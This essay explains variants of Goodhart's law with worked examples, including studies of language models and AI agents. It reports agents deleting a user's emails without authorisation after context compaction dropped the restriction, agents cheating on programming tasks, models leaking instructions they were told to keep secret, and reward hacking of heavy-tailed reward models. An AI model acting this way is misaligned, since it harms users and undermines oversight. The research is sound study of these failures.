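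This is Neth's first objection to the condition. It guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. The archive that starts at (1, 1) is protected in the same way, because the worst the script can do is remove all the aids. Suppose that u could fall to −2, for example through titles that mislead readers, and that each unit below zero lowered G by a full point. The script would then continue to (12, −2), where G is 1.46, and the neglected archive would have been better left alone. The recommender system has a similar limit. Its optimiser stops at zero diversity because a negative amount would use as much of the squared budget as a positive one.

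His second objection is that Compactness excludes any goal whose value has a lower limit. If nothing can be worth less than −1, then all feasible states are worth at least −1, and the set of them is unbounded once the floors are ignored. But optimising a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Compactness is an odd requirement to apply to the archive, because the formula √m + √u has no value when u is negative and values have to be invented for archives that can't exist. The condition holds if each unit below zero lowers the value by a full point, but fails if the losses level off. Either way, the real archive's value falls from 3.46 to 3.16.

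Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest possible G, at least one unmeasured feature is above its floor. In that case, a full optimiser necessarily misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some unmeasured feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. In that case, a full optimiser makes things worse than they are today.

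If G = √m + √u, the single best archive is (5, 5), so Minimal Balance holds from any starting point. An archive without usability aids is worth at most 3.16. Actual Balance therefore holds from (3, 3), which is worth 3.46, but fails from (1, 1), which is worth 2. If G = m + u, both conditions fail, because (10, 0) is as good as any archive can be. These results match what happened in all three cases.

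Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, because the theorem already establishes that the unmeasured features end at their floor, and Actual Balance assumes that the result is worse with a feature at its floor. Its advantage is that people can judge whether it holds. An archivist might have no opinion about closed and bounded sets, but could probably say whether readers are better off with today's archive or with the best possible archive that has no titles. That judgement requires only a ranking of archives, whereas compactness also depends on differences in value and can fail after a rescaling that leaves the ranking intact.

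Neth also defines two measures of the loss from using a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* compares the end result with the best feasible state, and *actual proxy loss* compares it with the starting state. For the archive with square roots, the ideal loss is 1.31. The actual loss is 0.30 from (3, 3) and −1.16 from (1, 1), which is a gain. Measuring and maximising the full goal would be worthwhile if the resources needed to do so were worth less than 1.31 in the same units.

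Neth acknowledges that the results leave a lot open. They describe the long run and don't establish how soon the harm arrives. Early damage is possible because the route is arbitrary. A script that started at (3, 3) by deleting every usability aid would pass through (3, 0), where G is only 1.73. The basic model has no uncertainty, so the proxy measures its own features without error, and nobody in it behaves strategically. Neth also considers several remedies and finds serious problems with all of them.

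### Paying people for part of a job

Economists reached a similar conclusion about employees thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many people earn a fixed wage even when they would respond strongly to bonuses and their employer has good measures of output.

In their model a worker divides effort t among several tasks, at a personal cost C(t). The employer gains B(t) from this, but sees only a set of noisy measurements x, and pays a wage of

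w = αᵀx + β

where β is a fixed sum and α lists how much each measurement adds to the wage. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise expected pay minus personal cost. The fixed sum is the same whatever the worker does, so only α influences the choice. A task that affects none of the measurements earns nothing.

The employer sets α to make the combined surplus of both parties as large as possible:

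B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

The last term is the cost of making the worker's income depend on luck. It increases with the worker's risk aversion, r, and with the measurement errors, whose variances and covariances make up Σ.

Suppose now that a worker minds only the total effort, however it is divided among tasks. A bonus for one task then draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding any one task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure, and that the best bonus can be zero. Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill what the tests covered instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, and wanted a fixed wage. In the model, a fixed wage can be best even if the tests are excellent measures of what they cover. Factories have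 the same problem when they pay by the piece, because workers may make more pieces at lower quality or stop looking after the machines.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer can choose how strong to make the incentive, whereas the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two theorems always pushes its metric as far as it can. The comparison is harder to apply to software, because a fixed wage makes sense if people do a reasonable job without a bonus, but a script does nothing unless it has something to maximise.

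Another of their results applies more easily to the archive. An employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. Here, software would deduplicate the data below the level of files, where savings are easy to measure, and librarians would manage names and folders.

Holmstrom and Milgrom take their evidence from other people's studies of firms. For instance, electronics companies tend to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when some aspects of selling are hard to measure. This fits the model, but such patterns can have other causes.

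### Compressing a language model's memory

Language models allow a more direct test, because their developers also have to choose what to keep in limited space. A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To avoid repeating calculations, each layer stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every earlier token. This *key-value cache* grows with the length of the text. To save memory, developers use *eviction policies*, rules for deleting some of the entries.

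Compression also happens on a larger scale. An AI agent that works on a task for hours eventually fills its *context window*, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. In a process developers call *compaction*, the software running the model then usually has it summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary.

Developers often judge both kinds of compression by average scores on standard tasks. If the argument is right, compression should preserve those scores while removing things they don't measure.

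Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, looked for this in the key-value cache. They tested five eviction policies on two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They used 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions a program can check, such as answering in a particular language. In the main experiment, they added an instruction before each IFEval instruction that told the model not to disclose its instructions. They compressed only the instructions, then either made an ordinary request or asked the model to repeat its instructions.

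The models still followed the IFEval instructions well at high compression, but they began to reveal text they had been told to keep secret. At the most extreme compression they leaked less, because they had lost the text they would have leaked. Anyone who tracked only the IFEval scores would have thought the compression did almost no harm.

The reason is how the policies choose what to keep. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones and deletes everything in between, so an instruction near the beginning loses most of its entries. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the instructions, the IFEval instructions were affected instead. Recency is a proxy for importance here, but it doesn't reflect which instruction matters more. Not all the policies favour recent text. TOVA keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the last token, and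 it tended to preserve the secrecy instruction in either position.

Chen and colleagues then changed the policies to keep the same share of each instruction's entries. They scored the change by averaging the gain in accuracy and the reduction in leaks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At medium to high compression, StreamingLLM improved by 0.22 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen. H2O, another policy, gained only 0.006 on Llama, well within the margin of error. Equal shares alone were also not enough. A policy called K-Norm already treated the two instructions almost equally, but it kept the wrong tokens from each and did badly on both.

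Some of their other tests provide little support. They repeated the experiment with longer prompts from a question-classification task and found the same pattern at 1,000 to 2,000 words, but a weaker one at 2,000 to 3,000. Above that, the models leaked their instructions even without compression. On two further datasets, compression did not meaningfully reduce task performance, probably because the models didn't need the compressed examples to answer the questions.

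### Instructions lost in summaries

An agent that loses an instruction in compaction may do what the user has forbidden. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

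The summary had kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 that had lost it (37%). Repeating the restriction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because the summaries and mailboxes were identical. Losing the restriction was not the whole problem, since 13 sessions still had deletions just after a reminder.

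Wang and colleagues then tested this on a larger scale. They inserted 15 such restrictions and preferences, one at a time, into long records of chats, tool use and online research, and had several systems compress the records. The systems kept 17% of the instructions on average. Among 126 instructions already present in real programming tasks, the best system kept 28.6%. Results varied widely with the material, from 6.7% to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini.

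One result supports the idea that features compete for space. The summaries stayed about the same length whether the original had 10,000 tokens or 100,000, so in longer records far more material competed for the same space. In one dataset, the summaries kept about 90% of the instructions at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell steadily as the records grew. Having a small model list the instructions separately, and software attach the list to the summary, solved most of the problem. Over 90% of the instructions were then kept, and agreement with them on two-choice questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

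*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) checked whether ordinary task scores held up, which these experiments did not. Agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch and trained small language models, with compaction thresholds ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Changing the threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens.

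The programming task came with three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. The models were explicitly told to preserve the user's constraints when summarising, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules. By the tenth compaction 1.93 were missing, and by the thirtieth 2.65, because each summary was based on the previous one and nothing restored a lost rule. Part of the increase may reflect the mix of models, since the GPT models compacted very often at the lowest setting and also lost the most rules.

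Salle and colleagues think the scores held up because the goal of these tasks is fixed and the agent's work is saved in files. An agent that forgets what it has built can check the files, but it can't recover a forgotten rule that appeared only in the original instructions. They suspect that models write down what they need to continue the task, which doesn't include a ban on copying.

In 44 recorded programming sessions with real users, containing 269 constraints, compaction lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. This is close to what we would expect from the argument, because a finished feature is easy to check, while leaving something alone as instructed leaves little trace in the product.

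Several of their results are less favourable to the argument:

- The summaries in the real sessions kept 81% of all constraints, far more than the 17% that Wang and colleagues found. The 17% comes from instructions that the researchers had inserted into unrelated material, mostly with smaller models, so 81% is probably the better guide to everyday use.
- Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. Much of the loss therefore depends on the model, and better summaries may prevent it.
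- Scores didn't always hold up. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers with the most frequent compaction and about 0.60 with less. Cruder ways of summarising cost some models up to 20 points.
- When agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules can't explain why they started.

A larger gap between these studies and the theorem is that nobody had searched for the eviction policies or summaries that gave the highest benchmark scores, so the losses occurred under little optimisation pressure. The studies show that a good average score can coexist with the loss of particular instructions when space is short, but not what a full optimiser would do. Training may soon provide a better test. Salle and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes programming software, already trains its Composer model to write summaries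 as part of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. If such a reward depends only on whether the code works, then by this argument training should gradually remove from the summaries any instruction that working code doesn't require.

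## Regressional Goodhart: selecting for the error in the metric

The theorems about omitted features assume that the proxy measures the features it includes without error. Real metrics contain errors, and these alone can make a high score misleading.

Suppose the designer of the hypothetical archive, whose figures are again invented, chooses from a hundred existing layouts the one that saves the most storage. Part of that layout's lead probably comes from the error in the metric, X, such as a batch of scans that happens to compress well.

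### How much of a high score is error

Let G have mean 0 and variance 1 across the layouts, and let X have mean 0 and variance s². Both follow normal curves, and X is independent of G. For any number b, the covariance between the score M and the remainder G − bM is

1 − b(1 + s²)

which is zero when b = 1/(1 + s²). For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so with this b the remainder averages zero at every score. Therefore

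E[G given M = m] = m/(1 + s²)

If s² = 1, the error varies as much as the goal, and the expected goal is half the score. In units of one standard deviation of G:

| | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score of the winner | 3.55 | 4.58 |
| Average goal value of the winner | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| Average goal value if the designer could choose by G itself | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A designer who promises readers an improvement of 3.55 will on average deliver 1.77. Searching ten times as many layouts adds 1.04 to the score but only 0.52 to the goal.

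Choosing the layout with the highest score is still right, because expected usability rises with the score. The best-scoring layout of a hundred is less usable than an average one only about 1% of the time.

This advice assumes all the scores are equally reliable. A layout that scores 3 with s² = 1 has an expected goal value of 1.5, but one that scores 2.5 with s² = 0.25 has an expected goal value of 2. If the designer knows that some measurements are noisier than others, the best choice may not be the layout with the top score.

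Decision analysts call the overstatement the *optimizer's curse*. In the simplest example in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), three alternatives are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each with an unbiased error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen alternative is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average, even though each estimate is unbiased.

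When the alternatives' true values differ, the analyst picks the right one more often and the disappointment shrinks, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they attribute the mistake to a faulty simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the analyst chooses correctly 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported.

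Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a belief about how much the alternatives are likely to differ and pulls each estimate towards the average accordingly. With normal curves, this gives the formula above. Finding s² is difficult because the analyst can calculate only the total variance, 1 + s², from the scores, and not how much of it is error. To separate out the error, the analyst has to measure G directly for at least some layouts, for example by timing readers.

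### Rare errors of enormous size

So far, more searching has always helped. This result depends on the distribution of X, particularly its *tail*, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

Suppose the tool that reports the savings has a bug. It affects one layout in 1,000, regardless of how good the layout is, and inflates the score by anything from fifty points to many millions. The inflation varies so much that the layout with the most inflation wins, however good or bad it is. Everything else is as before, with s² = 1.

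| Layouts searched | Chance that the bug strikes at least one | Average G of the winner without the bug | Average G of the winner with the bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The bug hardly matters when the designer is choosing among ten layouts, but with 10,000 the designer is practically certain to choose one affected by the bug, which is no better than a layout picked at random.

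The variation in how many points the bug adds matters as well as its rarity. If the bug always added fifty points, a search of 10,000 layouts would find about ten affected ones and select the best of them. The average G would dip, recover to about 1, and continue to rise with further searching.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, as 1/x³ does. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. The normal distribution has very light tails. Fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above its mean are also at least five above it.

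*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post that grew into a conference paper, explains why the difference matters. A high total can come from moderate amounts of G and X, or almost entirely from one of them. If both are standard normal and the total is 6, a split of 3 and 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as 6 and 0, so a high scorer usually has a fair amount of each. If both instead have a heavy-tailed density proportional to exp(−√|x|) and the total is 600, a split of 600 and 0 is about 25,000 times as likely as 300 and 300. High totals then come almost entirely from G or almost entirely from X, and if X has the heavier tail, they come almost entirely from X.

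### Weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the top fraction α of options by score and calculate the correlation between M and G among those. They do this for several pairs of distributions, mostly with G and X independent. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation approaches zero, making further optimisation useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, making further optimisation harmful.

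Normally distributed errors produce what has been described as a very weak version of Goodhart's law. With an error variance of s² = 1, the correlation between the metric and the true goal G falls to about 0.18 among the millionth of options that score highest on the metric. But those options have an average G of 3.5, which is higher than the average in any less selective group.

If G is uniform between 0 and 1 and X is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero at some cut-off and stays there. Raising the cut-off further leaves the average goal value unchanged. This happens because the exponential distribution is memoryless, so however large an error an option needs to reach the cut-off, its expected excess beyond that point is the same.

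When the error follows a power law, with density falling like x^(−β), the average amount by which it exceeds a threshold grows with the threshold. With β = 3.5, errors above x average about 1.67x. Suppose two options both pass a cut-off score of 100. The option with a goal value of G = 1 needs an error of at least 99, so its score averages 166. The option with G = 0 needs an error of at least 100, so its score averages 166.7. The worse option therefore tends to score higher, which makes the correlation between score and goal value negative among options that pass. As the cut-off rises, the average goal value of these options first improves, then drops back to its baseline, as it did with the storage bug.

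El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from their power-law results. If the baseline correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, and one of their own cases contradicts it. When the goal also follows a power law, but with a much thinner tail than the error, selection in their example becomes harmful only at about the top 1 in 4 million, whereas the rule of thumb would have set the limit at the top 1 in 256. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches 1 and hard optimisation works very well.

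They also report a puzzling result from numerical calculations with a uniform goal and log-normal errors, in which the average goal value rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it cannot last, because log-normal errors are heavy-tailed enough that the average must eventually return to its baseline.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

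In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a language model to produce outputs that score well on a *reward model*, a second model trained on human judgements. They usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from its original version, hoping to keep its outputs near those that the reward model scores accurately.

Penalising divergence from the baseline can fail even if the divergence stays tiny. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the baseline's scores have a heavy upper tail, an output distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the baseline is arbitrarily small.

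The construction makes very large errors more common, though still rare. Suppose that an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so that errors above a million occur once in 10^18 outputs. The optimiser raises their frequency to one in 100,000. This adds at least 10 to the average score, but the average goal value barely moves because the other 99,999 outputs are the same as before. The frequency has risen by a factor of 10^13, but KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of that factor, about 30, by the new frequency of one in 100,000. The result is about 0.0003 nats, compared with 1.4 for best-of-10. Achieving the same gain with errors above a thousand would require 0.15 nats, so exploiting the rarest and largest errors takes the least KL divergence.

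When errors are normally distributed, raising the average error by ten standard deviations requires a KL divergence of 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed goal, relaxing the KL penalty raises the goal's value without limit.

Best-of-N selection is safer here than training because it makes no output more than N times as likely. It would need about ten trillion draws to make those errors as common as in the example. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how fast the score can grow under best-of-N for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. It also proves that the Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in probability more heavily than the KL divergence does, can restrain the score where a KL penalty fails.

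"Catastrophic" is a misleading word for Kwa and colleagues' result, as a reader of the blog post complained. It means only that the goal ends up no better than in the baseline. If X is independent of G, selecting for a high score can't push the average G below its baseline level. Kwa and colleagues replied that they were echoing "catastrophic forgetting", the term for a model losing an old skill when it learns a new one.

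The theorem also doesn't establish that training will find these distributions. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, in which case the goal might improve too. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target, because making the errors larger is then the easiest way to raise an already high score.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

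Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat had written. The scores were roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but the Llama texts are a more realistic baseline.

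Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the study also included a direct search for high-reward token sequences. The best sequence found scored only about two points on Starling's scale, and Llama would practically never generate it. Using it for 1% of outputs would increase the KL divergence from Llama by 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

This is modest evidence for light tails. It covers only two small, old models, and a sample of 30,000 will usually miss anything rarer than about one in 30,000. The tests also measured the reward M, not the error X. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in X would show up in M unless heavy tails in G cancelled them out, but the study did not check the errors against human judgements.

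Later papers don't change this conclusion much. Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails in reward-model scores, but the tests didn't find heavy tails, and in one set of experiments Zhang and colleagues create them themselves. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail separately for each prompt, choose more cautiously where it is heavy, and report better results than with fixed strategies. However, their scores can't exceed 1, and they call a tail "heavy" when many answers score close to that maximum, whereas the theorems use "heavy" for a different property.

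Measuring a proxy's errors requires outcomes that somebody has labelled as good or bad. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses such labels to compare the proxy's ranking of a fixed pool of candidates with their true quality.

If errors in reward models were light-tailed and independent of quality, strong optimisation should not make quality fall. Kwa and colleagues point out that quality did fall in earlier experiments. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

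### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They also redefine the outcomes, mainly by what happens to the average G among options that score above a cut-off, as the cut-off rises:

- **No Goodhart:** the correlation between M and G stays positive above some cut-off, and the average goal value approaches its maximum.
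- **Benign:** the correlation approaches zero, but the average goal value still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** above some cut-off, the average goal value stays below a fixed level that is lower than its maximum. The correlation doesn't matter.
- **Strong:** the average goal value approaches its minimum.

The definitions overlap. Any strong case is also weak, and the case of normal G and X fits both "no Goodhart" and "benign", because the correlation is positive at every cut-off while it shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it benign. The words "weak" and "strong" have also changed their meaning since El-Mhamdi's earlier paper with Hoang:

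| Goal and discrepancy | Average goal value as the cut-off rises | Name in 2024 | Name in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both normal, independent | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform goal, independent exponential error | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to the baseline | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, larger errors for worse options | Falls to the minimum | Not considered | Strong |

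For jointly normal G and X, with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average goal value above a high cut-off m is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = s² and c = 0, this is the shrinkage formula again. They require the goal to vary more than the discrepancy, which guarantees that a + c is positive. But a + c is also the covariance between G and M, so in the normal case, any proxy that is positively correlated with the goal in the baseline keeps helping on average, however strongly the optimiser selects for it.

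They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but they prove this only for jointly normal variables, and Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to the general claim. Suppose the goal value G is standard normal, and the score is exact for any layout more than one standard deviation from the average. For the layouts in between, the score has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The score is unbiased and all the tails are light. Yet nearly every layout with a very high score is a middling one with a large error, because outstanding layouts are far rarer. Kwa and colleagues state that the average goal value then approaches 0. It approaches 1, because a layout at the upper edge of the middle group needs a slightly smaller error to reach the cut-off. With either limit, the average stops rising, whereas it would rise without limit if the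 same large errors affected every layout.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, the goal follows an exponential distribution, and the error follows a power law and tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. The average goal value above the cut-off m falls like 1/m^(b−1), where b now measures how quickly the tail of the error thins out. With b = 3, doubling the cut-off divides this average by four. They stress that, surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. This is true for a given cut-off, but fewer options reach that cut-off when the tail is lighter. If the optimiser instead keeps a given, small enough fraction of the options, the average goal value is about the same for any b.

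El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown how harmful optimisation can be when the metric's error depends on the goal value, G. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, but its tail is heavier where G is lower. The average value of G then falls without limit as the optimiser pushes the score up.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with users' satisfaction. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the highest true value of any version was 56,539. The researchers acknowledge that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

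*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of best-of-N selection exactly for a small set of possible outputs. If the proxy overrates rare bad outputs, the true reward rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as N increases, but if the largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They are right that nobody has shown that those conditions hold. But nobody has shown that the conditions for the strong form, such as errors that grow as quality falls, are typical either. Without measurements of how errors relate to quality, the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one default over another.

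### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

Statisticians knew long before Goodhart that extreme measurements tend to overstate what they measure. They call this *regression to the mean*, and a sceptic may reasonably object that it has nothing to do with Goodhart's law. With normal errors and s² = 1, layouts that score 4 have an average goal value of 2, whether or not anyone chooses layouts by score. Goodhart said a regularity would collapse under pressure, and this one doesn't. The correlation does fall among the top scorers, but mainly because their scores are so similar, and the same would happen in any narrow range of scores.

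Manheim and Garrabrant include the variant because the lower correlation among the selected states meets their definition of a Goodhart effect. They consider it the most fundamental of the four effects because every inexact metric has it, and write that "it cannot be avoided". They don't claim to follow Goodhart's original meaning, so there is little to dispute about the history.

When errors are normally distributed, the sceptic has the better case, because the measure works as well at high scores as at average ones and a designer who knows s² can correct for the overstatement.

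Heavy-tailed errors are harder to dismiss as ordinary regression to the mean. In the archive with the faulty savings tool, nobody changes any layout and the error is unrelated to quality. Ordinary layouts that score 2 have an average goal value of about 1. A designer who extended that rule to a score of 1,000 would expect a goal value of 500 and get 0. This case is hard to tell apart from extremal Goodhart because the relationship fails at scores far above any that anyone had checked, even though selection alone causes the failure.

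## Extremal Goodhart: the relation breaks at extreme values

Extremal Goodhart happens when a search reaches proxy values so unusual that the relationship between the proxy and the goal seen in the baseline no longer holds. A designer who has studied typical options then can't use them to predict how good exceptional ones will be, although they could if the errors were only regressional.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. The first is the underfitting mentioned earlier, in which the designer's model of the relationship is too simple. Suppose that usability in the hypothetical archive, G, depends on the fraction of storage saved, s, as G = 100s(1 − s), and that the designer has only seen archives that save up to 20%. (These figures, like all the others about the archive, are invented.) In that range, the straight line 80s + 0.7 stays within 0.7 points of the true value, an error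 that few user studies could detect. At s = 0.9, the line predicts 73, but the true value is 9.

In the second form, a change of regime, the system works differently beyond some point. Suppose 40% of the archive's 2 TB is repeated data. Deduplication can then save up to 800 GB without changing anything a reader sees. Once the duplicates are gone, saving more space means discarding unique data, leaving ordinary compression aside.

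Better measurements of the baseline help with the first form, because with enough precision the designer would see the curve bending. They don't help with the second, because data on archives that save less than 40%, however precise, contain no sign of what happens above that level.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It calls the extremal kind "especially scary" because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. That description fits a change of regime better than it fits an oversimplified model. On the invented curve above, usability levels off at 50% savings and then declines gradually, so a designer who kept measuring it would have plenty of warning.

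### A correlation inside a circle

In Garrabrant's geometric example, the score M and the goal value G both follow standard normal curves with a correlation of 0.8, but only options inside a circle of radius 5 can exist, so M² + G² is at most 25. The circle excludes only about one point in 5,000, so the correlation barely changes. Anyone who studied the baseline would conclude that the average goal value is 0.8 times the score.

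| Proxy value M | Goal value the trend predicts | Highest goal value possible | Average goal value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 2.39 |
| 3.65 | 2.92 | 3.42 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| 4.5 | 3.60 | 2.18 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

The trend works well at 3, but from about 3.9 onwards it predicts goal values that are impossible. At M = 5 only one option is left, and its goal value is 0. (Garrabrant writes the boundary as M² + G² < n and puts the end point at M = n, but it should be √n.)

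Random sampling would almost never get that far. The best of 1,000 draws scores about 3.2 on average, where the trend is still accurate, and fewer than one option in 100 million scores above 4.5. But a script that edits an option step by step to raise M doesn't depend on lucky draws and could move directly to the edge of the circle.

Without the circle, the regressional effect would remain. An option that scores 4.5 would have an average goal value of 3.6, so the score would overstate the goal by 0.9, but higher scores would still be better. The circle lowers the average goal value by another 1.6 and makes it fall as the score rises.

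Heavy-tailed errors can also make the goal value fall, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved, so a fall alone is not enough to diagnose extremal Goodhart. To tell the two apart, somebody has to examine the winning options and find out whether they scored well by luck or whether the metric means something different at such high scores.

### Removing duplicates from training data

Developers *pretrain* language models on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and much of that text is repeated. Removing the repeats usually produces better models. A storage system deduplicates by replacing each extra copy with a reference, but deduplicating training data deletes the copy altogether.

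*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented case of optimising a proxy too far. The team, at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, built its dataset from 96 snapshots of the web collected by the non-profit Common Crawl. Basic filtering left about 36 trillion tokens.

To judge each version of the data, they trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on different random samples of it, then averaged the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks of common sense and knowledge. In the main deduplication tests, each model was trained on 350 billion tokens. Every version contained more than that, so the more heavily deduplicated ones didn't score worse merely because they ran out of text.

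To find near-copies as well as exact ones, they used a method called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words, applies 112 hash functions to all of them, and keeps the lowest result from each function. The chance that two documents have the same lowest result for a given function equals their similarity s, meaning the share of sequences they have in common. The software sorts the 112 results into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group. The probability of this is

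1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

or 56% for documents that are 70% similar and 98.8% for those that are 85% similar. From each cluster of duplicates, the software keeps one document at random.

*FineWeb*, a longer report by the same Hugging Face team, says they first assumed that more deduplication is always better. They started with the newest snapshot and worked back to the oldest, removing every document that matched one they had already processed. When this barely helped, they tried deduplicating each snapshot separately, so a page could remain once in every snapshot that contained it.

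| Deduplication | Tokens left | Benchmark result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36 trillion | Starting point |
| Across all snapshots | 4 trillion | Little better than none |
| Within each snapshot | 20 trillion | As good as RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset |
| Within each snapshot, then by web address | 5.6 trillion | Worse than within each snapshot alone |
| Within each snapshot, then by repeated lines (three versions) | 2.9 to 4.4 trillion | Worse than within each snapshot alone |

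Penedo and colleagues plot the scores but don't give the exact numbers. The chart runs from 42% to 48% accuracy, so the scores differ by at most six percentage points.

They then took one of the oldest snapshots, from late 2013, and compared what deduplication across all snapshots had kept with what it had removed. It had kept about 31 billion tokens and removed about 460 billion. (They describe the kept part as 10%, though these counts imply about 6%.) To make the comparison fair, they deduplicated the removed part on its own, which left 171 billion tokens. Models trained on 28 billion tokens of the removed text did better than models trained on the same amount of kept text. They found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting in the kept text.

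Replying to a question from kimcando in *Regarding to the newly updated indexes(writen as deduplication issues)*, a FineWeb developer explained that by the time deduplication reached the oldest snapshot, a document could survive only if it was unlike every other document in the dataset, and the survivors were mostly nonsense or oddly formatted. A decent page tends to stay online for years, so Common Crawl collects it repeatedly.

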